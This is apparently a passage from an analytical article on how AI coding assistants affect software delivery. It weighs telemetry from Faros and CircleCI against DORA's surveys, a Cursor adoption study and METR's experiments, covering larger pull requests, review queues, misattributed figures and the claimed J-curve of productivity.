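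Faros and CircleCI have published telemetry from thousands of teams. Both concluded that AI has moved teams' problems from writing code to checking and releasing it. Faros sells software for tracking engineering work and AI spending, and CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, so both stand to gain if customers reach the same conclusion.

### Larger changes

The effort of writing code by hand limits how much a developer puts into one change. AI removes much of that effort, so a developer who would have submitted 100 lines may submit 300. The reviewer then has more to read and is more likely to miss a fault. If the release fails, the team has more code to search and more to undo.

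In its March 2025 report on generative AI, DORA called it "possible, even likely" that changes were growing, but it inferred this rather than measuring it. It relied on its own earlier research for the claim that larger changes are slower and less stable. The 2025 survey asked about batch size, but DORA did not include it among the outcomes it compared with AI adoption.

Telemetry supports the first step of the argument. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers about two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the average pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review) was 51.3% larger and touched 59.7% more files. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the company's 2025 study found a 154% increase in size, but that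 study covered a different set of teams, so the two figures do not show that changes have since shrunk.

Releases may have grown in size even more than pull requests did. In the same 2026 data, developers merged 16.2% more pull requests each, while teams deployed 11.7% less often. If team sizes stayed the same, each deployment contained about twice as much changed code (1.162 × 1.513 ÷ 0.883 = 1.99). This estimate is rough because only about a tenth of the dataset included deployment records.

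The second step, from larger changes to more failures, is harder to check. Faros found 57.9% more incidents a month and 242.7% more incidents per pull request. For both figures to be true of the same teams, the number of merged pull requests would have to fall by more than half, yet Faros found that the number per developer rose. The averages probably come from different teams, or a few teams that started with very few incidents distort the ratio.

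How well DORA's explanation fits depends on which figure is right. The monthly incidents and merged pull requests imply about 36% more incidents per pull request, which is less than the growth in size, so larger changes could account for the whole increase. If the true increase is 242.7%, a pull request 50% larger would have to be more than three times as risky for size alone to explain the rise, so something else is probably wrong with the code or the review. Faros has not yet adjusted its bug and incident figures for size but plans to.

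Faros' design has other weaknesses. AI use generally rose over the two years, so a team's quarters of highest use mostly came late, and Faros had no comparison group of teams that didn't use AI. The effects of a round of layoffs or a new incident-tracking system would therefore look like effects of AI. Faros also reported only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which tends to favour large estimates.

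### Limits after the code is written

A change passes through several stages before customers can use it, and AI may speed up only one of them. The hours in this example are invented.

| Stage | Before AI | Coding time halved | Coding time halved, longer review queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Review and corrections | 6 | 6 | 6 |
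| Testing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting for the next release | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| **Total** | **80** | **76** | **88** |

Halving the coding time shortens the whole process by only 5%. DORA's change lead time stays at 72 hours because it is counted from the commit. Developers who write faster also submit more, and if reviewers cannot keep up, every change waits longer. The last column adds 12 hours to the queue, which makes the whole process 10% longer than it was before coding sped up.

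DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes code piling up at manual security reviews and fragile release systems. Faros' records show a similar queue. At high AI use, the median wait for a first review was 156.6% longer, and the median time in review was 441.5% longer. Teams also merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review. A long queue could make releases less stable as well as slower, because people may skip review or bundle the waiting changes into one large release.

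CircleCI's data support the same conclusion. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) summarised the company's analysis of 28.7 million workflows from September 2025. A workflow is an automated series of steps, such as building the code and running its tests. The median team's workflow runs rose 15% in a year on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished work, but fell 7% on the main branch, the shared version from which teams usually release. Even among the top 10% of teams, activity grew by almost half on feature branches but by 1% on the main branch.

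CircleCI compared one year with another, not heavy AI users with light ones, so only the timing connects these changes to AI. Its main-branch figure is also an imperfect proxy for delivery, because a team that merges five changes at once will trigger fewer runs while shipping just as much code.

Main-branch workflows succeeded 70.8% of the time, the lowest rate in over five years. Powell and Schmitt described the failed workflows as failed attempts to merge into production. But many of these failures happened before release and would not count towards DORA's change failure rate. The low success rate shows that teams had more trouble integrating code, but not that customers encountered more faults.

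Neither company's records show the higher throughput that DORA found in 2025. Faros found that developers completed 33.7% more tasks and 66.2% more epics (large pieces of work that span several weeks), but its smaller set of deployment records shows fewer releases and much longer lead times. One possible reason for the disagreement is that DORA compared people at a single time, while Faros compared each team with its own past. DORA's respondents who saw more work being finished may also have overestimated how quickly it was reaching customers.

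Faros and CircleCI disagree about whether good engineering protects a team that adopts AI. Faros reports that organisations that had strong engineering practices before adopting AI suffered the same decline in quality as the others, which contradicts DORA's amplifier claim. Powell and Schmitt think AI amplifies existing strengths, because the top 5% of CircleCI's teams increased their main-branch activity by 26%. Bowley noticed in *More code, less delivery* that the average pipeline in this top group lasts six seconds. That is hardly long enough to build and test a substantial product, so the group is poor evidence of how excellent teams use AI.

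### Faros' figures are not DORA's

Faros' 2025 study of over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams found that with AI, developers complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests, but reviews take 91% longer. These are the best-known numbers about AI and delivery, and people often attribute them to DORA. Faros also found no significant correlation between AI adoption and delivery across whole companies. However, there are far fewer companies than teams to compare, so the company-level analysis could easily miss a real effect.

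wphillipmoore (2026), in *R0007/2026-03-20/C015*, credited all three figures to DORA's 2025 report and rated the claim "almost certain", although the page is a fact-check. One likely source of the confusion is Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, an article in which the company set its own numbers beside DORA's findings.

The mistake misrepresents DORA's findings. DORA did not count tasks or pull requests. Its 2024 survey linked heavier AI use to slightly faster reviews, and its 2025 survey did not find that delivery stayed flat.

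Faros' newer figures have also been misattributed to DORA. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) attributes Faros' 242% rise in incidents per pull request to DORA's ROI report. The post also mentions a change failure rate that rises from 5% to 6%, which does come from DORA but is a sample input for a calculator, not a research result.

### A dip before the gains

People need practice with a new tool, and organisations need time to change their review and testing, so results may get worse before they get better. DORA warned in its March 2025 report that new technology can bring "near-term decreases in productivity and impact". Harvey's comments to TechTarget later that year implied that throughput recovers "before instability goes down".

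DORA's 2026 ROI report presented this as a J-curve, a line that dips below its starting point and then climbs well above it. DORA says the dip occurs because people spend time learning the tools, developers have to check what the AI produces, and testing and approval have to expand to handle more code.

DORA calls the curve a "conceptual model" and says its depth and length are unpredictable. The accompanying calculator assumes productivity drops 15% for three months. For 500 employees who each cost $176,000 a year, the drop costs $3.3 million (500 × $176,000 × 0.15 × 3/12). DORA supplied these numbers as examples for companies to replace with their own, so the 15% is not a measured effect of AI.

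DORA writes that it has consistently seen such a curve with other changes, including platform engineering. Its surveys cannot show one for AI because they question different people each year, and their results match the curve only in part. People with higher AI adoption reported higher productivity in both 2024 and 2025, so the surveys did not find the dip in productivity that the calculator assumes. DORA describes the rise in instability as temporary, but both surveys found it and neither could show it ending. A curve without a stated depth or length is also very hard to disprove, because any bad result can count as part of the dip.

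CircleCI's later updates offer a better test because they follow the same kind of record through 2026. *5 takeaways from the State of Software Delivery Q2 Pulse report* (Schmitt, 2026) presents data from more than 20 million workflows run in March. In that second-quarter edition of CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), median main-branch throughput was level with the year before, instead of down, and success rates had begun to rise.

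The third-quarter update used more than 22 million workflows from August. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, CircleCI's newsletter, 2026) reported that main-branch success rates had recovered from their low and that developers were repairing broken builds sooner. But the median main-branch workflow ran about 1.7 times a day, almost the same as in the second quarter. Since the first quarter, the number of workflows active on a typical day had risen 40% on feature branches and 17% on main.

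This partly supports the idea of adjustment, since teams got better within a year at producing code that passes its tests. But reliability improved while speed did not change, which is the reverse of the order Harvey described. The comparison is loose because a passing build is not the same as a stable release.

The update also narrows down where the bottleneck might be. If failing builds had been the main obstacle, fixing them should have let more work through. Human review is one remaining candidate. Confident Commit suggests another, which is that organisations use their extra capacity to start more work instead of finishing it. The newsletter illustrates the cost with Little's Law, a formula for stable systems:

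average time per change = average number of changes in progress ÷ average number finished per week

If a team finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress, each change takes two weeks on average. If AI lets the team keep 40 in progress but it still finishes 10 a week, each change takes four weeks. The formula does not explain why the team cannot finish more.

### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

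*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design than either company did. It matched 806 open-source projects that had added settings files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed over time. This method is called difference-in-differences. For example, if adopters went from 100 lines a month to 150 while the matched projects went from 100 to 120, the estimated effect would be 30 lines a month. The comparison removes trends that affect both groups equally, which Faros' design could not do.

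In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from a tool that scans code for likely problems rose by 30% on average, and code complexity rose by 42%. Both increases lasted. This is close to the opposite of a J-curve, because the benefit came first and the drawbacks followed.

He and colleagues found that more complex code slows later work, but they doubt that this alone ended the gain, because they estimate that complexity would have had to rise by roughly 300% to cancel it. They think many developers grew frustrated and stopped using Cursor, and the gain did last longer in periods when developers were still updating its settings. If that is right, the fading is weaker evidence of how steady AI use affects a team.

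After He and colleagues accounted for project size, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, so most of the extra warnings came with the extra code. Complexity was still about 9% higher. These results are consistent with DORA's concern about volume, but the researchers measured the size of whole projects, not individual releases.

The Cursor study's results do not carry over easily to the companies in DORA's surveys. Half the projects had three or fewer contributors, and volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees can. A settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much the project used it, and the matched projects may have used other AI tools. The study did not measure deployments or incidents, so it cannot confirm either of DORA's delivery results.

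### Believed time and measured time

Randomised experiments give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but they have mostly measured how long individual tasks take. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested 96 Google engineers on one complex task and estimated that AI cut the time they took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, got a different result with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks by 16 developers. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but their logged task times showed that they took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) announced in February that its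 follow-up experiment was unreliable because some developers refused to take part without AI and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but could not tell by how much.

METR compared what developers believed about their speed with how long their tasks took, and its result shows that people can misjudge their own speed. That result is often given as a reason to doubt DORA's respondents, but DORA compared survey answers about a person's own work with survey answers about a team's releases, and both can be accurate. In the invented example with the longer review queue, the customer waits eight hours longer even though the developer saves four hours.
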